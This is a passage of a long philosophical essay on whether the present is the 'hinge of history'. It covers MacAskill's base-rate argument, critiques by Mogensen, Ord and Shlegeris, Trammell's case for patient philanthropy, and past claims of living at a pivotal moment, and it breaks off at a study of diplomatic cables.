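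He then estimates how many people are still to come. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and only a billion people live in each century, there will be 10,000 trillion of them. If people also settle one in every thousand of our galaxy's 100 billion stars, with the same population around each, the total is about a trillion trillion, or 10^24. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then

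1,000,000 ÷ 10^24 = 10^−18

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill says this is about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack. With only 100 trillion people to come, the probability would still be just one in 100 million.

A tiny prior doesn't by itself make a claim unbelievable. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them all out, the chance of getting that order was about 1 in 10^68. You should still believe that you got it, because you can see the cards. But suppose you deal out another pack and the cards come out in perfect order, with each suit running from two to ace. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but a much better explanation is that nobody shuffled this one. Even if you had been 99.9999 per cent sure that somebody had, the one in a million chance that nobody did is far larger than 1 in 10^68.

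MacAskill calls the hinge hypothesis "fishy", meaning that it is unlikely and that a fairly ordinary mistake would explain why it seems true. People can easily exaggerate the importance of their own time, so he thinks that if an argument seems to show that we are among the most influential people ever, the argument is probably wrong somewhere. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he says he would have no such suspicion if he had concluded that he was living in the 1,047th most influential century.

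The comparison is good, but we know how a shuffled pack behaves, whereas we have only a rough idea of how often people in ordinary centuries would find seemingly good evidence that theirs was the hinge. In his post, MacAskill suggests that people might find such evidence in one ordinary century out of a hundred. If people at the real hinge would certainly find it, the evidence has a Bayes factor of 100. It would then raise his prior for our century from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

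### How much evidence would be enough?

Suppose we start with the prior of one in 100 million and want to reach a posterior of one in ten. The prior odds are 1 to 99,999,999 and the posterior odds are 1 to 9, so the Bayes factor has to be

(1/9) ÷ (1/99,999,999) ≈ 11 million

MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. For comparison, he says that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, a common threshold for significance, has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that 100 counts as "decisive" evidence. The arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in are informal and concern technologies that don't yet exist, and he says that few outside critics have examined them closely. He can't see why they should count as evidence three million times as strong as a good trial.

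That comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would have a combined factor of over 14 million. Fifteen independent arguments for the hinge hypothesis are harder to find, since much of the case from growth, extinction risk and lock-in depends on the same forecasts about AI.

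Even so, MacAskill's own discussion of growth shows that a single observation can greatly raise a tiny prior. Growth can't continue at today's rate for 10,000 years. He says that if you give even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, you should give at least a 10 per cent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10 per cent equally among 100 centuries gives ours a chance of 1 in 1,000. Before we considered growth, its chance of being the most influential of the next ten million centuries was 1 in 10 million. A fairly uncontroversial fact and a modest guess about when influential times occur have therefore raised the probability 10,000-fold.

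MacAskill accepts updates of roughly this kind. In 2019 he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, after considering growth, our early place in history and everyone living on one planet. He added that the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". In his later chapter he calls the hinge claim "quite unlikely" but doesn't give a number. Ben Snodin reasonably regrets the missing number in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*. A reader who sees only the figure of one in a million trillion could think that MacAskill dismisses the hypothesis, when his last published estimate went as high as 1 per cent.

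A weaker claim is that ours is one of the ten most influential centuries, but its prior is only ten times higher. Comparing ourselves only with people in the next thousand years raises the prior much more. If there are 100 billion of those people, the prior of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, and raising that to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000. MacAskill agrees that this version is much more plausible, but he thinks it is also harder to find good reasons why we should have more influence than people in 2300.

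### When nobody knows how many people there will be

Mogensen points out that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes humanity will survive. One repair is to claim that the *expected* number of future people is vast, which someone who fears extinction this century can accept. But Mogensen shows that the prior is then no longer tiny.

Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. It would be a mistake to use 1/E(N) as the prior, where E(N) is the expected value of N. MacAskill did something similar in a 2019 post. He gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. That made the expected number of centuries at least a million, so he set the prior for ours at one in a million. But if each of the 10 billion possible centuries had a one in a million chance of being the most influential, the chances would add up to 10,000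 instead of 1. MacAskill corrected the post in March 2020 to say that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts for n centuries.

The self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/n only when we know that N is n. When we don't, we have to average those probabilities over all the possible values of N:

Pr(we are among the million most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

This can be very different from 1/E(N). Suppose someone tosses a coin and puts one ball in a bag for heads or 1,000 for tails, and in either case marks one ball. You then draw a ball without looking. The expected number of balls is 500.5, and 1/500.5 is about 0.2 per cent. But your chance of drawing the marked ball is just over 50 per cent, because half the time it is the only ball in the bag.

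Mogensen supposes that there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he was writing are the last. If they are, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1 in 7,700. That possibility alone therefore contributes

0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

to the prior, which is at least thirteen orders of magnitude (ten trillion times) higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The result doesn't depend on being very pessimistic. If the chance that we are the last generation were only one in a million, the prior would still be more than 100 million times higher than MacAskill's.

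Raising a prior of 1 in 77,000 to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600. That is still large, but two independent pieces of "decisive" evidence would be enough.

The claim that we are highly influential *and* that a vast future follows still has a very low prior. Nearly all of Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, where being among the million most influential people is relatively easy because there are so few others. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, his calculation doesn't change our chance of being among the million most influential. MacAskill had already said in a 2020 forum comment, *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, that he meant only the combined claim.

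People who agree with Parfit can't easily avoid the combined claim. That claim excludes a generation that could have saved humanity and failed, though MacAskill would count such people as influential. But someone might think there is a 30 per cent chance that we live at the hinge and that, if we do, humanity has an even chance of surviving and having a vast future. They would then give the combined claim a probability of 15 per cent, and would have to explain why that is so much higher than its prior probability. Only people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed can avoid this. Mogensen has shown that MacAskill's figure is the wrong prior for Parfit's claim, but anyone who accepts the claim and has some hope for humanity still needs very strong evidence.

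Mogensen also considers whether the base-rate argument could be based on the number of people who have already lived. That number is at least 100 billion, so the prior of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000, however few people come after us. He replies that MacAskill can't rely much on this, because MacAskill believes that people today have more influence than people at any earlier time, and so must think the evidence for that belief is strong enough to overcome a low prior.

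### Ord's case for early times

Toby Ord agrees that if MacAskill's prior were right, the evidence probably couldn't overcome it. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argues that the prior is wrong because it treats early and late centuries alike. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once. If each century has a 10 per cent chance of such an event, provided none has happened before, the chance that it happens in the first century is 10 per cent, in the second 9 per cent and in the third 8.1 per cent. Earlier centuries are therefore more likely to be decisive.

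Nobody knows the real chance of a decisive event in a given century, so Ord uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance at 1/(n + 2) after n uneventful periods. He slightly prefers a variant that gives 1/(2n + 2), because he thinks the real chance is more likely to be near 0 or 1 than in between. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a decisive event, the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002 by the first rule and 1 in 4,002 by the second.

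Ord then argues that we should measure history by the number of people who live through it, not by time. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century counts as roughly a twentieth of history instead of a two-thousandth. This raises the prior to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent by the second rule, and he thinks the evidence could easily push it above 10 per cent.

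MacAskill replied that the argument felt like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. If we used Laplace's rule for physical strength, the first person would have to be 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if she knew that billions of others would follow. The probabilities also don't add up to one. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives only a three-quarters chance that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be. The answer also depends on where we start counting, and MacAskill sees no clear reason to choose the first humans over the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution.

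Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength in a population of known size. One person's strength doesn't prevent a stronger person from being born later, whereas extinction prevents every later event. This is a good answer to the first objection and partly answers the second, because Ord is estimating when a decisive event will occur, and nothing guarantees one. But people might be unable to influence such an event, so he needs a further argument that they could. He regarded the exact formula mainly as an illustration, and cared more about the general point that the prior should decline over time.

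Ord admitted that the formula has another problem. Laplace's rule, counted in centuries, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have lasted this long without a decisive event. In his first comment, he had suggested that people who couldn't choose between the two priors should combine them, which would keep the probability fairly high. Another commenter replied that 2,000 uneventful centuries are strong evidence for the prior on which such events are very rare, and Ord agreed that this could reduce or even eliminate the effect of combining them.

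Measured by population, history so far is about 20 periods as large as the coming century. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 21 chance that all 20 would pass without a decisive event. If we began with equal confidence in Laplace's rule and in a prior on which such events almost never happen, 20 uneventful periods should reduce our confidence in Laplace's rule from 1 in 2 to 1 in 22. The rule gives the next period a 1 in 22 chance of a decisive event, so the overall probability is about 1 in 484, or 0.2 per cent. The result would change if we divided history differently, but it is much lower than Ord's 5 per cent and vastly higher than one in a million trillion.

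Another commenter got a similar answer by averaging several simple patterns, in which influence rises over time, falls, peaks once or stays level. After allowing for the fact that causes come before their effects, the commenter tentatively put the chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries at 2 per cent, an average of 0.2 per cent per century. Both results are within MacAskill's range of 0.1 to 1 per cent. They are too rough to confirm that range, but they suggest that being unsure about the prior leads to a probability that is small but not astronomically small.

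### Is it our influence that is strange, or our earliness?

Ord also objected that MacAskill's method proves too much, since it seems to show that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in next century. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, developed this objection in a 2020 forum post. He took the 2019 post's assumption that civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. If every century is equally dangerous, this assumption implies that each century's risk of extinction is about 0.00000009 per cent, or less than one in a billion. Someone who thinks the risk this century is more like 0.1 per cent must either reject the assumption that a very long future is that likely or accept that this century is exceptional.

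MacAskill replied in *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)* that the base-rate argument doesn't imply anything about how high the risk is or how long humanity will last. Even a high risk wouldn't make us especially influential if it stayed high for many centuries or if nobody yet knew how to reduce it. Shlegeris accepted that his objection doesn't apply to the corrected version of the argument.

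His other objection is harder to answer. He thinks the surprising thing is that we live so early, not that we may be influential. If humanity has a vast future, it is already extraordinarily unlikely that a random person would be among the first 100 billion, yet we seem to be. Once we accept that, it isn't much more surprising that we are influential too.

A commenter called Lukas shows why with an example in which 10^100 people will ever live. The chance that a random person is among the 10 billion most influential is 10^−90, and the chance that she is among the 100 billion earliest is 10^−89. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an early person is influential is

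Pr(influential | early) = Pr(early | influential) × 10^−90 ÷ 10^−89 = Pr(early | influential) ÷ 10

The size of the future cancels out. If a fifth of the most influential people live among the first 100 billion, an early person has a 2 per cent chance of being one of them, whether there are a trillion people in total or 10^100.

MacAskill called this explanation "exactly right" and agreed that our earliness is "an enormous update", though he thinks Ord makes it too large. He and Ord still disagree about how likely the most influential people are to live early. Early people can affect later ones but not the other way round, and an early lock-in would leave later people with little to decide. But later people will probably know much more about how to do good. MacAskill's chapter adds that having more people after you makes little difference, because the first person ever to live would have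 only twice as many people after her as the person in the middle.

MacAskill thought that our earliness raises the probability that we live at the most influential time far more than any argument about AI does. Another commenter thought this was an illusion. There are vastly more bacteria than humans, and vastly more neutrinos than bacteria, so by the same reasoning it is even more astonishing that we are human. We don't have to explain that before deciding whether AI is dangerous, because we already know that we are human. We also know roughly when we live, at least if our ordinary beliefs about the world are true.

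I think this largely removes the figure of one in a million trillion from the debate, but the card example still has some force. For someone alive this early, the probability of being among the most influential people might be 0.2 per cent or 2 per cent. The chance of a serious mistake in a long argument about the far future is surely higher than either. MacAskill is right to distrust such arguments, but we can't dismiss them without looking for the mistake.

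### Doomsday and simulation

The doomsday argument also uses the self-sampling assumption, but to estimate how many people will ever live. Suppose you think totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion are equally likely. Your chance of being among the first 100 billion people is 1 in 2 if the total is 200 billion and 1 in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. Finding that you are among them therefore favors the smaller total, and so an earlier end to humanity, by a Bayes factor of 1,000.

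Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by adding the self-indication assumption, which gives more prior weight to possible worlds that contain more people. The larger population in the example would start with 1,000 times as much weight, which exactly cancels the evidence for the smaller one. MacAskill accepts this assumption, but it makes no difference to his own argument, because he takes a vast future as given and asks how likely we are to be among the most influential people in it.

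According to the simulation argument, we may be wrong to think we live early in history. MacAskill included a version in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* but left it out of the chapter. If our descendants can simulate the past, they will probably run more simulations of the most influential period than of any other, just as historians today write more about the Industrial Revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. So people who seem to live at the hinge are especially likely to be in a simulation. If so, their future is probably short whatever they do, and they have much less reason to work on preventing extinction. Shlegeris thinks the base-rate argument mostly leads to the conclusion that we are in a simulation or that humanity's future is short. MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on simulations, because a more ordinary explanation for why we seem to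 live at the hinge is that some of the arguments for the hinge hypothesis are weak.

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that the possibility of simulation need not change what people at an apparent hinge should do. Suppose that people at the real hinge can affect 10^60 future people, and that 10^50 simulations contain people whose situation looks the same to them. If all of them try to protect the future, nearly all will waste their effort, but the real ones may still help 10^60 people. Shulman compares this with a less important time, when people can affect 10^55 future people and appear in only 10^42 simulations. People at that time are much less likely to be in a simulation, but the real ones can affect only a hundred-thousandth as many people. His reply assumes that most of what matters happens outside simulations, and he says the conclusion might be different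 otherwise.

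## Should people who care about the far future act now or wait?

A longtermist with $1,000 can give it away this year or invest it for people to spend in 2226. The better choice depends partly on who will have better opportunities to use it. MacAskill thinks the length of the future favours waiting, because if civilisation may last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries loses almost none of it. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $17 million over that time. The case for saving therefore seems strong unless the present is unusually influential.

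### What two centuries of interest can buy

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out this case in the most detail. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he asks how much a philanthropist should spend on present projects and how much to invest for later ones. As MacAskill describes the basic model, the good done at any time depends on how much the philanthropist spends, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and how good the opportunities are (their influentialness). A donor who thinks the present is special therefore has to compare how special it is with how much the money would grow if invested.

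In a podcast interview on patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), Trammell explains why he expects money to grow faster than the cost of doing good. Most people would rather have a benefit now than later, and interest rates reflect their impatience. If helping someone gets 4 per cent more expensive each year and investments return 6 per cent, a patient donor gains almost 2 per cent a year. After 200 years, the money could help about 45 times as many people. Trammell gives the example of land, where a hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent of the price of owning a plot outright. Someone who buys the plot and leases it out for a century therefore gets everything after that for about a tenth of the price.

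If investments return one percentage point more than the world economy grows, a fund's share of the world economy rises only sevenfold in 200 years. The fund's 17,000-fold growth is closer to what matters for someone buying medicine, while the sevenfold rise in its share is closer to what matters for someone trying to win a political contest against other rich people.

A fund might also be lost before it is spent, because a government seizes it, its trustees use it for something else, or humanity dies out. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* argues that donors should discount the future for such risks even if they think future people matter as much as present ones. The table shows what happens to one unit of money over 200 years if the chance of losing everything is the same each year.

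| Yearly chance of total loss | Chance of surviving 200 years | Expected money | Expected share of world economy, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 17,300 | 7.3 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 6,300 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 13% | 2,300 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 300 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.004% | 0.6 | 0.0003 |

A risk of 1 per cent a year leaves a large expected gain in money but none in share. Nobody has a good estimate of the real risk. Trammell said in an interview that he had no statistics on how fast institutions drift from their purposes, partly because those purposes are often unclear. ScotsCare, a charity set up about 400 years ago for poor Scots in London, still exists, but it is unclear whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or just about an urgent problem of the time. The 5 per cent return is uncertain too, since studies of long-run returns tend to leave out stock markets that went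 to zero, such as Russia's.

The best-known attempt to invest money for later generations did fairly well. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen over 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held about $4.5 million and $2 million, after paying out much of their money at the halfway point, as he had asked. But we remember Franklin's funds because they lasted, so their success is not good evidence of how such funds usually do.

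Extinction alone makes little difference to the table. At Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century, a fund's expected value would fall by about 30 per cent over two centuries. But this calculation includes only the effect of extinction on the fund. If money spent now could make extinction less likely, a donor who waits loses the chance to prevent it, and no later sum can replace that chance.

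### How fast to spend

Patience doesn't always mean spending nothing. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from the textbook case of someone who is the only source of money for some purpose and whose opportunities stay equally good. If a best plan exists, it is to spend a constant share α of the fund each year:

α = r − (r − δ)/γ

Here r is the rate of return, δ is the yearly discount, and γ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If γ is 1, every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and α equals δ. A donor who discounts by 0.5 per cent a year should then spend 0.5 per cent of the fund each year, even if it earns 5 per cent. If γ is instead 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, which means there is no best plan. Waiting a bit longer would always be better, so the donor would never spend the money and it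 would do no good.

MacAskill considers a similar worry, that the argument for waiting would apply forever. He replies that people will eventually learn more slowly, and that each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

The case for waiting becomes stronger when less patient people fund the same cause. In Trammell's simplest model, they pay for everything at first and the patient donor pays for everything later. In the forum discussion *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, he estimates that a patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich but impatient donor should start spending after about fifty years. A fund for raising human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years, until it owned a large share of the world's wealth. He admits that the fund would probably fail before then, but thinks trying would still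 do the most expected good. This will give people who distrust tiny chances of vast rewards a reason to doubt the method.

Trammell applied the same reasoning to Covid in 2020. He thought patient donors should keep saving their money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, because most of Covid's damage would come within a few years and governments would pay to limit it. Extinction and value lock-in would have such effects, so a longtermist who expects either soon can accept Trammell's rule and still spend now.

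The standard examples of patient giving don't help much with this choice. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that if a donor gave $10 billion to poor people today, they could invest it themselves at 7 per cent and have $8.68 trillion in a hundred years. That is a fair objection to making them wait for their own good, but it has less force for a longtermist, since people who don't exist yet can't invest money given today. A longtermist most needs to know the cost of reducing existential risk, and *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, which defends waiting, concedes that there is no simple model of how that cost changes over time.

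### Would you trust someone from 1600?

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge hypothesis doesn't depend on priors. He claims that influentialness has been rising, mainly because people know more and have better opportunities. Both should continue to improve, so people in the future will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill thinks a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the far future should have passed any money on to us. Nobody then knew about supervolcanoes or the danger from asteroids, or could have done anything about them. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that a murdered body would bleed when the murderer was present. They also thought slavery was natural and approved of torturing heretics. MacAskill considers moral progress the most important difference between then and now, because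 someone with those values would have had very different priorities from ours.

MacAskill admits that the comparison is less clear for 1920 and 1970. By 1970, computer pioneers such as Alan Turing had written about possible dangers from AI. But there was little anyone could do about AI or engineered diseases, and scientists had not yet thought of nuclear winter or agreed that people were warming the climate. Philosophers began to study population ethics seriously only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone would have reliably put reducing existential risk first without that work.

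We may look as ignorant to our successors as earlier generations look to us. MacAskill says we don't know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a lesser one, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. A donor who waits can use any answers found in the meantime.

The moral part of the argument depends on what moral progress is. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill considers someone who thinks values are just what a person happens to care about. A Victorian with that view wouldn't want to give money to people with modern values, however well they understood the world, and might at most set up a foundation to promote Victorian values. MacAskill leans towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, so he is more willing to trust people who come later.

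Mogensen notices a gap in MacAskill's historical evidence. MacAskill says that we are more influential than people were in 1600, 1920 and 1970, but says little about whether people in 1920 were more influential than people in 1600. All three comparisons would also be true if influence had stayed flat for centuries and then peaked today. To establish a trend, MacAskill would have to compare past times with each other.

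Even if knowledge really does increase over time, influence over the future might not. People in 2100 will understand the risks of building the first superintelligent AI far better than we do, but if somebody builds it in 2040, that knowledge will come too late. Europeans in 1600 could safely leave the threat of asteroids to us because no large one hit Earth in the meantime.

### What counts as spending?

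Mogensen also thinks the argument fits badly with MacAskill's definitions. Influentialness depends on what a person *can* do. Bad moral beliefs make someone less likely to choose the best option, but they don't obviously reduce their ability to choose it. A slaveholder in 1600 could have freed his slaves even if he saw nothing wrong with keeping them.

Mogensen handles ignorance of facts by imagining people who try to do the most good and judging the result by our own beliefs. This method also works for moral error. But influentialness covers only direct spending, and someone in 1600 who tried to do the most good might have invested the money instead. We would have to imagine someone who wanted to do good specifically *by direct spending*, which is an odd thing to want.

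The larger problem is defining direct spending, since MacAskill treats some ways of spreading values as investment and others as spending. If an investment is anything done for the sake of the distant future instead of an immediate benefit, which is the obvious general rule, then nearly everything longtermists do is an investment, including working for a treaty to prevent nuclear war or researching safe AI. The rule would leave them little choice to make between investing and spending directly.

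Trammell also told Wiblin and colleagues that he was wary of calling everything investment. Recruiting people, he said, counts only if they in turn are willing either to give or to go on saving. If they spend everything the next year, the recruiter has only delayed the spending. He added that investors create new wealth, whereas recruiters mostly redirect money that people might have put to good use anyway.

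One way to distinguish acting now from waiting is to ask who makes the final decision. A trust fund leaves it to later people who may know more, while a treaty settles something now. This distinction fits the reason for waiting, which is that later people will choose better. Some cases are mixed. Teaching people to value future generations, for example, tries to settle the aim but leaves the details open.

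Mogensen's last objection would apply even with a clear definition. Suppose a unit of money spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1970 and 100 today, and that investing it instead would have done just as much good each time. The value of direct spending has risen a hundredfold, but this trend gives no reason to prefer either option. To decide whether to invest, we need to know how the difference in value between the two has changed, and MacAskill doesn't examine that.

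### The next thousand years

To justify spending now, a donor only needs to show that we are among the most influential of the people who will live in the next thousand years. But MacAskill's best arguments that the present is unusual do little to support that claim.

One of those arguments is that we are early. In a passage from *The Abolition of Man* that MacAskill quotes in his 2019 post, C. S. Lewis points out that each generation has power over its successors, and that the last generations will have the least because so few people come after them. But he imagined that one dominant age would have the most power, rather than the first generations. That age would throw off its ancestors' traditions and be able to make its descendants whatever it pleased. His example was the hundredth century.

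Another argument for acting now is that we may have more influence while everyone lives on one planet. Besides the danger of a single disaster killing everybody, MacAskill gives two reasons. The world economy is tiny compared with that of an interstellar civilisation, so a given sum is a larger share of it. We can also talk to almost anyone almost instantly, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

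MacAskill thinks the fact that we live on one planet should greatly raise our estimate of our influence, especially because the economy is so small. But people in 2300 will probably still live on one planet. Even if they settle the solar system, light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt, so they could reach everybody easily. And if a fund grows faster than the world economy, its owners may control a larger share of it in 2300 than now. These arguments are reasons to think people in the next few thousand years will have more influence than people in the millions of years that follow, but not that we have more influence than our great-grandchildren will.

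MacAskill argues that even if the present is enormously influential, it matters whether some later time will be even more influential, because the obvious response would be to save resources for that time. He adds that if superintelligence will soon determine everything that follows, as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued it might, then the present is the most influential time. Anyone who finds that conclusion implausible should also doubt the forecast.

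His first reply is right only if the fund survives until the money is spent. By the table's figures, a donor whose fund has a 1 per cent risk of being lost each year can expect 2,300 times as much money in 200 years. If extra money stays equally useful, spending now is justified only if the present is 2,300 times as influential as that later time, not just slightly more influential than every other time. But a donor who cares about share of the world economy can expect no gain from waiting, and one who doubts that any fund could survive should spend now even if people in 2226 will have better opportunities. So living at the most influential time is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify acting now.

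MacAskill wrote in 2019 that longtermists might have reason to put significant resources into the work that would be best if the hinge hypothesis were true, whether they thought the hypothesis was 30 per cent likely or only 0.1 per cent likely.

### From saving to preparing

Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, report that by January 2020 MacAskill had lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction in the next hundred years, and that AI stood out less to him than before as a pivotal technology. He wanted effective altruism, the movement he helped to found, to get its ideas and culture right so that it could still have influence in one or two hundred years, rather than try to grow as fast as possible like a start-up. In his 2022 chapter on the hinge of history, he similarly treats his conclusion as part of a case for investing.

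*What We Owe the Future*, which came out later that year, gives more weight to the chance that we will soon lose our influence. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. His advice includes learning more and keeping options open, as a patient donor would, but also working on particular dangers now.

By 2025 he was arguing mainly for immediate preparation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon speed up research so much that governments face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons or who owns resources in space. They consider leaving these problems to future AI systems, which may be much better at solving them. This is the same argument for waiting, except that it relies on AI systems being wiser than us rather than our descendants. They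 reply that people will have to make some of the decisions before such help arrives. Later that year, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urged the movement to work on making the transition to a world with advanced AI go well.

These reasons are compatible with much of his earlier case. He had already called rapid technological progress the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential, and he mainly changed his mind about how soon the critical technologies might come. He can still believe that people in 2226 will be wiser than we are, as long as he thinks there is a fair chance that the important decisions will have been made by then. He also doesn't have to believe that ours is the most influential time there will ever be.

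A short timescale doesn't rule out saving, either. *“Patient vs urgent longtermism” has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends spending to both patient and urgent longtermists, but is slightly more favourable to saving in the urgent case. Someone who expects a crisis in ten years may do best to keep some money until it is clearer what would help, and a fund that has to last only ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the risk of losing it is 1 per cent a year.

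## How well do people judge the importance of their own time?

Anyone who spends money now because this century looks pivotal assumes that people can recognise a pivotal time while living in it. People have claimed to do so for more than two thousand years, and we can compare some of their claims with what happened next.

### One moment in ten thousand ages

In the third century BC, Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He warned that if the king hesitated, the other rulers would form an alliance, and then nobody could ever annex their lands. MacAskill quotes him to illustrate salience bias, in which events around us look important because we can see them, while we take the past for granted and can hardly imagine the future.

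Li Si is an odd choice of example, because he was largely right. The king completed his conquests in 221 BC, and emperors went on ruling China through appointed officials, with interruptions and many changes, until 1912. But Li Si was wrong that the chance would never return. When the Qin dynasty collapsed, several of the old states reappeared, and the founder of the Han dynasty had reunited most of the country by 202 BC, though he had Qin's institutions to build on. Li Si also had a motive to exaggerate the urgency, since he wanted the king to act.

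John Adams, later the second American president, made a similar claim about constitutions in 1787. He wrote that Americans had "the best opportunity, and the greatest trust" that Providence had given to so few people since Adam and Eve. The Massachusetts Gazette's *Preface* reprinted the passage that April, a few weeks before the constitutional convention met in Philadelphia. Adams was then American minister in London, where, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 18*, he had time to write because the British government refused to negotiate with him. He mainly wanted to answer a French critic of America's state legislatures, but he was also hearing about unrest in Massachusetts. His wife Abigail reported that he thought it "a critical moment".

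Like Parfit, Adams started from the speed of change. His *Preface* opens with three or four centuries of inventions that he thought would have astonished the most refined nations of antiquity. He predicted that American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that if they began badly, only an accident could put them right. In the book's conclusion, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *John Adams predicts a glorious future for America under the new Constitution*, he wrote that his generation's institutions would influence, and perhaps decide, the "liberty or servitude" of millions of unborn people.

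He was right about influence, since the constitution of 1787 is still in force. But his generation did not settle the question of servitude in its most literal sense, because the founders left slavery in place. Americans abolished it in 1865, after a civil war, so a later generation deliberately corrected a bad beginning. It is too early to judge the part about thousands of years, since fewer than 240 have passed.

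By the 1950s, people were making such claims about the whole species. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who made the term "Axial age" famous, argued in a 1958 book on the atom bomb that humanity would either perish or change morally and politically. He also feared totalitarian rule, which would leave people alive but without freedom. Almost seventy years later, humanity has neither fought a nuclear war nor changed in the way he called for. Governments have relied on deterrence, treaties and a good deal of luck. Jaspers set no date, so he could still be right, but then people in 2100 may face the choice as much as his contemporaries did.

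Günther Anders, another German philosopher, said that a new age began with the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. In his *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), he called it the last age, however long it lasted, because people cannot unlearn how to destroy themselves. He was right that the danger would outlast the crises of his time. But a permanent danger, unlike Sagan's temporary time of perils, gives no reason to think that Anders's generation had more influence than ours. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war in a century at 1 in 1,000. By that estimate, both philosophers also overrated what the bomb could do.

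All four men were right that something important was happening, but they were less reliable about how long its effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. They are also a biased sample, because we remember Li Si for a conquest that succeeded and hear little about advisers who urged their kings into wars that achieved nothing. To find out how often people are right, we need a record that includes the forgotten events.

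### What the ideal chronicler could not write

There may be a limit to how well anyone can judge the importance of their own time. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the American philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as soon as it happens, and writes it all down. In 1618 the chronicler could record that Protestant nobles had thrown two Catholic governors out of a window in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew yet that it would last thirty years. Danto called statements of the second kind narrative sentences. They describe one event by referring to a later one, so only people who come afterwards can know that they are true.

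"We live at the hinge of history" is also a narrative sentence, since it compares the present with every later time. If Danto is right, nobody alive today can know it is true. But people can give it a probability, just as a well-informed observer in 1618 could have estimated the odds of a long war. The essay *What did Danto show?* concludes for a similar reason that his point has little practical importance, since everyone already knows they have to wait for confirmation of anything that isn't settled yet.

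The same essay describes a second obstacle, that people may lack the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent many hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils. They didn't notice the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left there. They didn't need to know the future to recognize these signs, but neither man was thinking about glaciers. This obstacle is more troubling for the hinge hypothesis than the example of the Thirty Years War, because the most important fact about our century might be something that nobody has a concept for yet, and more information about AI or pandemics would not reveal it.

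### Two million cables

The best direct test of how well people judge the importance of current events is *Predicting history*, by Risi and Sharma (2019), with Rohan Shah, Matthew Connelly and Duncan Watts. It studied 1,952,029 diplomatic cables that the US State Department stored between 1973 and 1979. Watts told Cosmos, in *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*, that Danto's argument had stunned him because it seemed to upset deep assumptions about human rationality.

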